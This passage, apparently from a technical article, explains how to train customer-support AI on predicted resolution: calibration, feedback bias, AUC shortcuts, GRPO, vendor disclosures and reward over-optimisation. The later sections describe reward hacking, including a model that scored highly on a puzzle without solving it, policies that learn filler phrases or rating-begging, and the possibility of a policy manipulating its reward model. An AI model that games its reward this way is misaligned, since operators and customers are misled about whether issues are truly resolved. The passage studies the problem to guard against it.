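The scores should also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of conversations scored near 0.8 have a recorded resolution. Engineers check this by grouping held-out conversations by score and comparing each group's average score with its actual resolution rate. Calibration is easy to lose when positive examples are rare. Han and colleagues raised the share of Love reactions in their training data from about 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a positive label by 111. A score of 0.5 on the enriched data therefore corresponds to a real probability of about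 0.9%. This probably explains why their baseline chatbot's average score was 0.022, about 22 times the real rate of Love reactions. Dividing the odds by 111 would correct the scores without changing the order of the answers.

How engineers split the data into training and test sets determines what the test measures. All messages from one conversation must go into the same set, as they did in Ribeiro's study, or the test will include conversations the model has partly memorised. Han and colleagues tested only on conversations that came after their last training example, which is closer to how a company would use the model.

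If a vendor serves many businesses, it should also keep some of them out of training. Otherwise the model can learn that one business's customers nearly always leave satisfied, and gain accuracy by recognising the business. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, trained models to predict an agent's progress in text-based tasks such as household chores and online shopping, and found that the prediction error rose by 138% in unfamiliar types of task. Two businesses' support queries surely have more in common than a text adventure and a web shop, so I expect a smaller increase, but a vendor can only find out by testing the model on businesses it wasn't trained on.

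### Customers who leave no label

The few customers who give feedback are a biased sample, and the direction of the bias varies. Snorkel AI's telecoms client found its survey responses skewed negative, while most ratings on Potteiger's fundraising platform were the top score.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* can correct part of the bias. The *propensity* $e(z)$ is the probability that a customer gives feedback, based on known features $z$ such as the type of issue. Each piece of feedback then counts $1/e(z)$ times, so that it also stands in for similar customers who stayed silent. The estimated success rate over $N$ conversations is

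$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i\,F_i}{e(z_i)}$$

where $O_i$ is 1 if customer $i$ gave feedback and $F_i$ is 1 if it was positive. To train a resolution model, engineers multiply each labelled example's loss by the same weight.

Suppose a company solves 90% of its 500 password problems and 40% of its 500 billing problems. One in ten password customers gives feedback, but only one in fifty billing customers does. The company receives 50 password responses, 45 of them positive, and 10 billing responses, 4 of them positive. The raw success rate is 49 out of 60, or 82%. Weighting each password response by 10 and each billing response by 50 gives $(45\times10+4\times50)/1000=65\%$, the true rate.

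The correction works here because customers with the same type of problem are equally likely to respond whether or not the AI helped them. Suppose instead that 3% of satisfied billing customers respond, but only 1% of dissatisfied ones. The company would receive 6 positive responses and 3 negative ones, and would estimate a 67% success rate for billing, although the true rate is still 40%. Weighting by issue type can't correct this error. The company would have to contact a random sample of silent customers, or check their accounts, to learn how their outcomes differ from those of customers who respond. The weights also make the estimates noisy, since one billing customer who clicks the wrong button counts as fifty.

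Some companies treat silence as a label. Fin counts it as success, calling it an "assumed resolution", while Han and colleagues counted the absence of a Love reaction as 0. Their model predicts whether a user will click a heart, and many satisfied users never do. Whether satisfied users click probably depends on the answer's style, because Love reactions often came at the end of a conversation, in response to a friendly goodbye. If it didn't, the model might still be good enough for comparing answers.

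### A high score for recognising easy issues

Some issues get resolved almost regardless of the answer, and others almost never do. A resolution model can therefore look accurate by predicting from the issue alone.

The usual measure of such a model is *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random resolved conversation gets a higher score than a random unresolved one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

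Take 200 conversations, half about easy issues, of which the company records 90% as resolved, and half about hard issues, of which it records 30%. A model outputs 0.9 for every easy issue and 0.3 for every hard one, whatever the answer. There are 120 resolved conversations and 80 unresolved ones, so there are 9,600 pairs to compare. The model orders 6,300 of them correctly (90 resolved easy issues against 70 unresolved hard ones), ties on 3,000 and gets 300 wrong:

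$$\text{AUC}=\frac{6300+\tfrac12\times3000}{9600}\approx0.81$$

The model gives every answer to the same query the same score. Under GRPO, every advantage would therefore be zero and the policy would learn nothing, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.81.

It gets worse if we suppose that answers do matter. Let half the answers to each type of issue be good and half bad. Good answers resolve 95% of easy issues and 50% of hard ones, while bad answers resolve 85% and 10%, which leaves the averages at 90% and 30%. Three models could then score as follows:

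| Information behind the score | AUC over all conversations | Ranks a good answer above a bad one to the same query |
|---|---|---|
| Type of issue only | 0.81 | No |
| Quality of answer only | 0.63 | Yes |
| Both | 0.88 | Yes |

A team that chose between the first two by AUC would pick the useless one!

Real predictors take this shortcut. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied models that predict whether a language model will answer a factual question correctly. They found that existing methods relied heavily on the subject and form of the question. If a language model is good at science and bad at history, for instance, a predictor can do well by telling science questions from history questions. They propose estimating how accurate a predictor would be from the question alone and subtracting that from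 its full score. A support team could do the same by training a second model on queries without answers. In the example above, this baseline would reach an AUC of 0.81, and the answers would add only 0.07 to reach the full model's AUC.

Han and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.85. Love reactions are concentrated in subjects such as companionship and personal writing, so part of the AUC may come from recognising the subject. This can't explain all of the model's performance, because its average scores for different versions of the chatbot, on a fixed set of prompts, also tracked the rates of Love reactions those versions received.

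A more direct check is to compute AUC separately for each query and then average the results. Online advertising has used this approach for years. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) introduced *group AUC*, which compares ads only within the same user and position on the page. For a resolution model, the groups would be queries $g$ with weights $w_g$:

$$\text{GAUC}=\frac{\sum_g w_g\,\text{AUC}_g}{\sum_g w_g}$$

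The grouped AUC leaves out groups whose outcomes are all the same, because they contain nothing to rank. The issue-type model from the example would score exactly 0.5. Teams should state how they computed the figure, since *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that software packages differ in whether "AUC" means the pooled version or the grouped one.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared a reward model's scores with an automatic verifier's results, within groups of answers to the same query that included both right and wrong answers. The median AUC was 0.92, but the mean was only 0.79 because the reward model failed badly in some groups. A policy trained on those queries would get misleading rewards, and a single average over all conversations would not show this. Support logs have only one answer per query, so to make this check, support teams would have to group nearly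 identical queries or have experts grade several answers to the same query.

### Answers the old policy never gave

Past conversations contain only the answers that an earlier policy or a human agent gave. The choice of answer depended on the issue, which can make good answers look bad. Suppose detailed answers raise the resolution rate by five points on every issue, from 89% to 94% on easy ones and from 26% to 31% on hard ones. The old policy gave detailed answers to 80% of hard issues but only 20% of easy ones. If the two types are equally common, detailed answers will have resolved 44% of issues in the logs and short answers 76%. A resolution model that can tell easy issues from hard ones will learn that detailed answers help. But if the difficulty comes from something outside the input, such as a fault in the customer's account, the model will learn to score detailed answers lower.

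Inverse-propensity weighting can also be used for this problem. If engineers know how likely the old policy was to give each answer, they can estimate how a new policy would perform by multiplying each logged outcome by the ratio $\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, which gives more weight to answers the old policy rarely chose. This works when there are only a few options, such as answering, asking a question or handing off, but it works badly for whole texts. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely, the ratio is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, and one conversation can dominate the estimate. And if the old policy never gave a certain answer, engineers can't use weighting to estimate how customers would have reacted to it.

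Paired comparisons remove the difficulty of the issue in another way. Annotators compare two answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$, to the same query, and the model learns a score $s$ such that

$$\Pr(y_a\text{ beats }y_b\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,y_a)-s(x,y_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Anything that depends only on the query adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, so the model gains nothing by recognising easy issues. The drawback is that the comparison comes from someone other than the customer, who received only one answer. Snorkel AI's team even had a language model write half of each pair, producing bad responses to go with good ones and good responses to go with bad ones. The language model that first picked out the good and bad responses agreed with the client's experts 54.8% of the time, and 67.7% after the team improved its instructions.

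Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired comparisons, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. A model trained on these single answers with cross-entropy loss was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. This is encouraging, but the experiment left out the hardest part of learning from support logs, which is that some queries are easier to resolve than others, and a model can learn to recognise those queries instead of judging the answers. Because Han and colleagues chose each answer at random, every query was equally likely to come with a 1 or a 0, so their model could not predict the label from the query alone.

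The most reliable remedy is to randomise the answers that customers receive. The AI could write two answers that both pass the company's checks and send one at random. Because the choice doesn't depend on the customer's account or patience, any difference in outcomes over many conversations comes from the answers. T-Tech already had data of this kind from its nine-day trial, which assigned 19,118 customers at random to five systems. Such a trial compares the average behaviour of whole systems. Randomising individual answers also shows which kinds of answer work for which issues.

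At a resolution rate of around 65%, a company would need roughly 1,400 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and more if it wanted separate results for each type of issue. Randomisation also doesn't correct labelling errors, so if the company counted silence as success, an answer that makes customers give up quietly would still score higher. The randomised data covers only answers the current policy writes, so the company has to collect new outcomes and retrain the resolution model as the policy changes.

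## Using the prediction as the reward

Once engineers have a resolution model, they can train the policy on queries from past conversations. The policy writes a new answer to each query, and the reward is the resolution model's prediction of whether that answer would resolve the customer's issue.

### One step of training

A training step starts with a real customer query and a copy of everything the AI could have looked up at the time. Stoianov and colleagues replayed saved customer records so that the AI could call its tools during training much as it would in a live chat. If it tried the same tool call a third time, the surrounding software refused it and returned a correction.

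The policy then writes a group of answers, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities so that the answers differ. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, sampled 16 answers per query when they trained OlaMind, a support model at ByteDance. Each of OlaMind's two rounds of reinforcement learning used about 52,000 examples and so needed rewards for about 830,000 answers.

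The resolution model scores the answers one at a time from the query, the evidence and the text. GRPO converts the scores into advantages, as described earlier, and then changes the weights. For token $t$ of answer $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The update raises the average over all tokens of

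$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

minus the KL penalty. The clip function cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a common choice, there is nothing to gain from making a token in a good answer more than 20% likelier than it was, so the update stops pushing there. The loop then moves on to new queries, and the updated policy writes the next answers. The resolution model usually stays fixed throughout. Nobody finds out along the way whether any of these answers would have helped a customer.

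Comparing a group of answers doesn't identify which part of an answer made it succeed, according to notes on a talk from AI Engineer, a conference series. If the best of four answers contains a pointless sentence about business accounts, the update makes that sentence more likely too, because every token gets the whole answer's advantage. These effects mostly cancel over many queries if pointless sentences appear as often in bad answers as in good ones.

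OpenAI's guide advises developers to avoid tasks where a lucky guess can earn a high reward, because the model can be right for the wrong reasons. If a resolution model lacks the customer's records, a plausible guess can earn a high reward even when it's wrong.

### Small differences, full-strength updates

As shown earlier, dividing by the group's standard deviation lets tiny gaps between predictions count as much as large ones. For example, suppose the resolution model scores four answers to one query at 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40, and four answers to another at 0.602, 0.600, 0.600 and 0.598. The standard deviations are about 0.141 and 0.00141.

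| | Best answer | Two middle answers | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, predicted resolution | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Query 1, advantage | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Query 2, predicted resolution | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| Query 2, advantage | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Query 1, advantage without the division | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Query 2, advantage without the division | +0.002 | 0 | −0.002 |

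This isn't a quirk of the numbers. For any group whose scores are not all equal,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}{\frac1G\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}=G$$

so the squared advantages always add up to the size of the group. A query on which the answers hardly differ therefore influences the policy about as much as one with a clear winner.

For the second query, the direction of that influence is nearly random. Suppose the true probability of resolution is 0.602 for the best answer and 0.598 for the worst, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The resolution model would then score the worst answer above the best 48% of the time. For the first query, where the true gap is 0.40, this would almost never happen.

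Random errors slow training but cancel over thousands of queries, whereas errors tied to a particular wording add up. For example, the resolution model might score eight equally good answers, giving 0.602 to the four that end with "Hope that helps!" and 0.600 to the others. The four with the phrase then get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. If the same thing happens on other queries, the policy will learn to end its answers with that phrase, even though the 0.002 difference means nothing to customers.

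Leaving out the division makes the second query's influence a hundred times smaller than the first's. Engineers can also add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the largest advantage is 1.32 for the first query and 0.18 for the second. A third option is to skip groups whose scores are too close together. To choose the threshold, engineers could paraphrase answers without changing the content and measure how far the predictions move. Score gaps smaller than that movement are probably not worth training on.

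### Scoring whole conversations

Scoring one message at a time can undervalue clarifying questions. Suppose a customer asks why a referral bonus is missing, without saying whether they invited a friend or accepted an invitation. Suppose also that 60% of these customers invited a friend, and that the right answer for a customer's situation resolves the issue 90% of the time. An AI that always assumes the customer invited a friend resolves 54% of these issues. An AI that asks first resolves 81%, if 90% of customers reply to the question. But a resolution model that predicts only whether the current message settles the issue would score the question near zero, and training on that score would teach the AI to guess instead of asking.

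Engineers can reduce the problem by labelling each message with how the whole conversation ended. The score for a question then reflects what followed similar questions in the logs, where the old system wrote the follow-up. If the old system resolved only half the issues where the customer replied, the question would score 0.45. That is still below the 0.54 for guessing, even if the new policy would handle the reply much better.

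A *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer, lets the new policy write its own follow-up. The two talk until one of them ends the conversation, and the whole conversation receives one reward. Engineers form a GRPO group by running several conversations from the same opening message and comparing them. Only the policy's tokens count in the update.

The voice-agent company PolyAI trains its model Raven this way. According to Henderson's *Reinforcement fine-tuning for voice agents*, PolyAI trained the simulated callers on logs with personal information removed. Engineers can set each caller's goal, attitude, way of speaking and made-up account details, so they can reproduce rare situations. Raven earns reward for completing the task, calling the right functions, and avoiding repetition and frustration. Much of PolyAI's core team met in Steve Young's laboratory at Cambridge,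 where Su and colleagues had built their restaurant system. PolyAI's approach is recognisably the same but uses far larger models.

Henderson argues that whole conversations are also easier to judge, since untrained people can usually tell whether a caller got what they wanted. That is surely right for a booking, which the system records, but less obvious for a technical fault that the caller still has to fix.

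Many support systems also rebuild the policy's input at every turn, with newly retrieved articles and instructions. This splits one conversation into several training sequences, which are harder to train on together. PolyAI avoids this by having Raven retrieve information within the conversation, so everything stays in one continuous text.

Simulated users introduce their own errors. In the bonus example, asking beats guessing only if more than 60% of customers reply to the question. Real customers often leave without replying, but a simulated user that always replies would make asking look worth 0.90, and the policy would learn to ask even where only half of real customers would reply. Simulated users also can't try the suggested fix unless engineers build a working copy of the account or product. Without one, they can only respond to how convincing the instructions sound. If engineers trained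 the resolution model and the simulated user on the same logs, the two may make the same mistakes, and a polite "thanks, that worked" from the simulated user would raise the score the resolution model gives.

Henderson gives no figure for how far PolyAI's simulated callers differ from real ones, and the difference is hard to measure. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a model to predict the next reply from a user or tool. Using a language model to grade the predictions proved unreliable, because it could give high scores to meaningless ones. A better test would compare how often simulated and real customers leave, ask for a human agent or reject an answer when the support AI follows the same policy.

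*Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes how researchers at Amazon focused on tasks whose results a program could check, partly to depend less on simulated users. *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* warns that an agent's training environment can corrupt its reward without anyone noticing. Simulation also takes more computation, since eight conversations with five messages from each side require 80 generated messages, while single-answer scoring requires eight.

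### What Fin and its competitors have disclosed

Fin's answer model, Apex, is the commercial product that most resembles this method from the outside. Intercom released version 1.0 in March 2026, after further training an open-weight model that it wouldn't name. VentureBeat reported, in its reporter's words, that the company had built reinforcement learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes". Fin's own announcement, *The age of vertical models is here*, credits post-training and evaluations built on its support data, but doesn't mention reinforcement learning or a reward. The AI team's profile page on Fin lists GRPO training as a research area but doesn't link it to Apex.

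None of these accounts says that Apex's reward came from a learned predictor. VentureBeat's phrase could equally describe a resolution model, a language-model judge tuned to agree with past outcomes, or a reward for resembling answers that had worked. So Apex isn't evidence for or against training on predicted resolution.

Fin's clearest public use of resolution data is in retrieval, rather than in the model that writes answers. Fin announced that it would train models on successful resolutions, starting with those that find and rank help articles. Fergal Reid, who leads Fin's AI group, later described a retrieval model tuned on resolution signals from live conversations in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, an interview with Bronsdon (2026). That model chooses what the answer model reads.

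Intercom reported a resolution rate of 73.1% for Apex 1.0, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A Fin page for developers gives the same gain as 2.8%, which is the relative change. One large gaming business's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%, though Intercom presumably chose that example because it was impressive.

Reid told Bronsdon that slower replies raise the resolution rate, perhaps because customers think the bot has done more work. Apex is faster than the models it was compared with, so this effect probably doesn't explain its gain, which might have been larger at equal speed. But if the logs mix a slow model that writes long answers with a fast one that writes short answers, a resolution model trained only on the text could score long answers higher because of the delay that came with them.

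Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations, according to Fin. If the first figure is also a relative change, a confirmed resolution rate of 30% would rise to 32.6%. Counting only confirmed resolutions is a stricter test than counting all resolutions, because customers who simply stop replying can't raise the number. But Fin attributes the improvement to both a stronger base model and new training data, and doesn't separate their effects.

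Decagon, one of Fin's main competitors, has come closer to describing this kind of reward. In *Engineering fast, performant AI agents through fine-tuning*, Lu (2025) writes that the company usually starts with supervised fine-tuning and then applies reinforcement learning, using GRPO among other methods. Rewards "may come from automated metrics, human preference data, or a learned reward model", though Lu adds that reward models are hard to build and doesn't specify which reward trains which model. In *Introducing Decagon Labs*, Lu (2026) reports that by March 2026, models Decagon had trained handled over 80% of its model traffic. A Microsoft customer story describes Decagon feeding live resolution rates and satisfaction back into its development, but a team can do that without using them as a reward, by reading a dashboard and changing the training data.

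Sierra's *Improving voice performance with post-training* describes training for style, to make spoken replies concise, clear, natural and free of repetition. A judge model and human reviewers both preferred the new version in most comparisons, and real callers less often asked it to repeat itself. Sierra summarizes the effect on calls as "same outcomes" in less time, so by its own account the training didn't make the agent resolve more issues.

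### OlaMind's staged training

ByteDance has published much more about OlaMind, which uses written criteria instead of the past outcomes a resolution model would use. Gao and colleagues began with chats from the company's best human agents, chosen for high resolution rates and five-star ratings. They used a language model to extract the reasoning and tactics behind the agents' replies. They then trained a model on this material, used it to help write new example answers, and fine-tuned OlaMind on the best answers.

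The first round of reinforcement learning then rewarded service quality, with no penalties for risky promises or invented facts. The team kept the best answers from that round and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. A second round added penalties for length, banned phrases, invented facts and business risks, such as admitting that the platform was liable. The table shows results for the strongest version on OlaBench, the team's own benchmark.

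| Stage | Overall score | Dialogue quality (1 to 5) | Business-risk rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.04 | 3.28 | 31.1% | 23.7% |
| First fine-tuning | 71.08 | 3.81 | 11.1% | 43.9% |
| First reinforcement learning | 79.66 | 4.25 | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Second fine-tuning | 74.24 | 3.85 | 16.6% | 38.6% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 83.64 | 4.03 | 8.7% | 19.7% |

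After the first round of reinforcement learning, OlaMind scored far above GPT-5.2 (70.58) and Gemini 3 Pro (70.84), both since superseded. It also invented or misused facts in 38.1% of hallucination test cases, much more often than the base model. The second round roughly halved that rate but slightly lowered dialogue quality. The final version still hallucinated more often than GPT-5.2, at 19.7% against 16.5%, so the overall score doesn't reflect a weakness that would matter to customers.

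The benchmark also favours OlaMind. The second round's penalties follow the benchmark's tests for risk and hallucination, and the team built the strongest OlaMind from the same commercial model that graded dialogue quality. Human experts ranked 200 samples much as the grader did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, but this doesn't show that the grader stays reliable once a policy has trained against it.

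The live tests are therefore better evidence. ByteDance randomly divided users between OlaMind and its existing language-model system. In community support, the final version produced a 28.92% increase in the share of sessions that users marked as resolved and a 6.08% drop in transfers to human agents. In livestream support, the increase was 18.42% and the drop was 7.12%. The paper's headline figures, +23.67% and −6.6%, are unweighted averages of the two settings.

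Gao and colleagues give no baseline rates, and in describing the tests they don't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If 40% of community-support sessions were resolved before, a relative gain of 28.92% would bring the rate to 51.6%, while a gain of 28.92 percentage points would bring it to 68.9%. The relative reading seems more likely. The reported gain for one type of query is 69.19%, which in percentage points would require a rise from at most 30.81% to at least 69.19%. A rise of 29 points across 14,100 sessions should also have given a much smaller p-value than the reported 0.004, at least in a test that treated each session separately.

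### Checklists compared with outcome prediction

OlaMind's reward includes a *rubric*, a weighted checklist for judging an answer. A language model writes a separate rubric for each query, using the company's service policy and sample answers from several models. A judge model then checks answers from the model being trained against the rubric. For the question "How many accounts can be verified with a single ID card?", accuracy has a weight of 5, completeness and brevity 4 each, and a friendly tone 3. Citing a help article that doesn't exist carries a penalty of 2.

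One of the sample answers to that question ends by begging the customer for a good rating and adding "love you". The rubric counts this as irrelevant material. A resolution model trained on ratings might well learn to score such requests highly, if customers who received them gave higher ratings. With a rubric, engineers can forbid a tactic before any customer has met it and see which item a low-scoring answer failed, whereas a resolution model outputs only a number.

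A rubric contains only what its writer thought to include, so an answer that repeats an outdated help article can satisfy every item. A resolution model can learn from past outcomes that the article's instructions no longer work. This is the main reason to take the trouble to train one.

Rubrics have errors too. If the judge simply added up the weights in the ID-card example, an answer that failed on accuracy and completeness but met every other requirement would still earn 15 of the 24 positive points. Another rubric, for a question the AI should transfer elsewhere, gives 5 points for the transfer but deducts 2 if the reply contains nothing else, although two of the sample answers contained only the transfer.

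OlaMind's reward combines the rubric with other terms in a weighted sum of nine parts. The maximum reward is 6.2, and a detected hallucination subtracts 3. Removing the rubric lowered the overall benchmark score from 83.64 to 81.88, while removing the hallucination penalty lowered it to 80.72. Removing the penalty also raised the hallucination rate from 19.7% to 32.7%, according to the paper's table (its text gives 27.7%).

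Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the T-Tech agent's answers, and Stoianov and colleagues turned the recurring errors into a checklist of 14 yes-or-no items, such as whether the answer confused the person who sent the invitation with the friend who accepted it. They kept the ten items that the trained agent failed in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than human agents did. They then replaced a general score for following the rules with these ten items and a penalty for missing what the customer needed. The share of cases in which the agent met the customer's need rose by 10 points, and the hallucination rate fell from 12.3% to 8.1%.

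Another T-Tech experiment shows that sensible criteria can be poor guides to outcomes. The team trained one version of the agent with an extra reward for matching templates of how human agents handled each situation. A judge model calibrated against human annotations rated this version above the final agent in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But with live customers, the template-trained version closed only 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent, and saved less than half as much operator time. A resolution model trained on T-Tech's closure records would at least have targeted closing conversations without an operator, although those records also count customers who gave up.

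## What happens when the predicted score is pushed too far

Training a policy on predicted resolution nearly always raises predicted resolution, and at first recorded resolution usually rises too. If training continues long enough, recorded resolution can stop improving or fall while predicted resolution keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

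Corbitt warns in *How to Train Your Agent* that in almost any training run that goes on long enough, the model will exploit the measure it is trained on. A colleague of his was training a model on Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. The model made no progress until about step 40, when its score shot up, and the colleague announced that they had solved the game. But the model had found a way to score highly without solving the puzzles.

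### Why training finds the predictor's errors

Predicted resolution is the true probability of a recorded resolution, $q$, plus an error:

$$\hat p = q+\varepsilon$$

An answer with quality $q=0.7$ that the resolution model scores correctly earns the same reward as one with $q=0.6$ that the model overrates by 0.1. Training makes both more likely, so it selects for overrating as well as real quality.

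The mildest case is random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real when the error is independent of quality, averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid\hat p]=\bar q+(\hat p-\bar q)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose the answers to a query have an average $q$ of 0.60, and that both $q$ and the error have a standard deviation of 0.05. Half of any apparent gain is then noise. If the policy writes 16 answers and engineers keep the one with the highest score, that score will average about 0.72, but only 66% of such answers will lead to a recorded resolution. This is still better than 60%, so noise of this kind makes the forecast too optimistic without making the answers worse.

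Answers get worse when the policy moves to a kind of answer that the logs don't contain. Suppose the true probability of a recorded resolution depends on the number of numbered steps, $s$, in an answer:

$$q(s)=0.60+0.04s-0.004s^2$$

Adding steps to a reply helps up to five steps and then starts to hurt. The old policy only wrote replies with one to four steps, and the best straight line through those four points is $\hat p=0.62+0.02s$, where $s$ is the number of steps.

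| Steps in the answer | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.696 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.504 | 0.86 |

On the logged answers, the prediction is never off by more than 0.004, so a test on held-out logs would show almost no error. But the prediction rises with every extra step, so a policy trained on it will keep adding steps. At 12 steps, the model predicts a resolution rate of 86%, while the company records 50%. A real resolution model is more flexible than a straight line, but it also has to extrapolate to answers unlike those in its training data.

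A feature can also mislead when its values stay within the range seen in the logs. If experienced agents number their steps and also know the right fix, the resolution model may score replies higher for the numbering. The policy can then learn to number its steps without giving the right fix. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also list the possibility that a policy actively manipulates the reward model. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might no longer hold once models could.

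### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they must judge new answers at each level of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

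They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

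where the starting policy scores zero and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon the proxy's errors take over.

For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$ to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain is back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always $e$ (about 2.72) times as far out as the peak. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$:

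| $d$ | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The proxy score rises all the way down this table, roughly in proportion to $d$. The actual gain is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping at a KL divergence of 4 still achieves 96% of the best possible gain. At a divergence of 55, the model is no better than it was before training.

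Putting the same constants into the best-of-n formula gives a peak at $d=1$ and zero gain at $d=2$. The fitted constants differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar improvement, so this result doesn't show that best-of-n is more dangerous. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

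The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The larger of the two policies tested started from a higher gold score and gained less, but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

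For a support company, recorded resolution corresponds to the gold score, so the curve describes the prediction gap. The experiment doesn't cover the recording gap, though the paper notes that labels can also differ from what people really want. Nobody has published $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a resolution model. The curve also can't hold exactly for a resolution rate, because a rate can't fall below zero. A company can expect a peak, but it can't calculate where the peak will be without collecting some real outcomes.

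### What later work confirms and revises

The rise and fall has appeared in many other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it even in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

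The 2022 experiment left open how much further a policy can go when its reward model has more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. The idea behind the formula is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so raises the limit on the gain by about 41%. The KL divergence worth spending doubles as well. Beyond that, the policy has used up what the data can tell it.

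To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square-root-of-log formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root barely improved the fit. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of KL-penalised training that reweights existing answers, but haven't yet tested the formula on a trained policy. Their theory also treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw, whereas a resolution model learns patterns that carry over from one answer to another. Still, a support company with ten times as many logs as its competitor should not expect to push its policy ten times as far.

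A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used the judges to train policies that write stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the less accurate judge reached a higher peak score from a separate gold model.

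In one set of runs, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961 Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge finished higher, at 542, even though that judge had agreed with the gold model only 60% of the time on the fixed test, compared with 83% for the trained judge.

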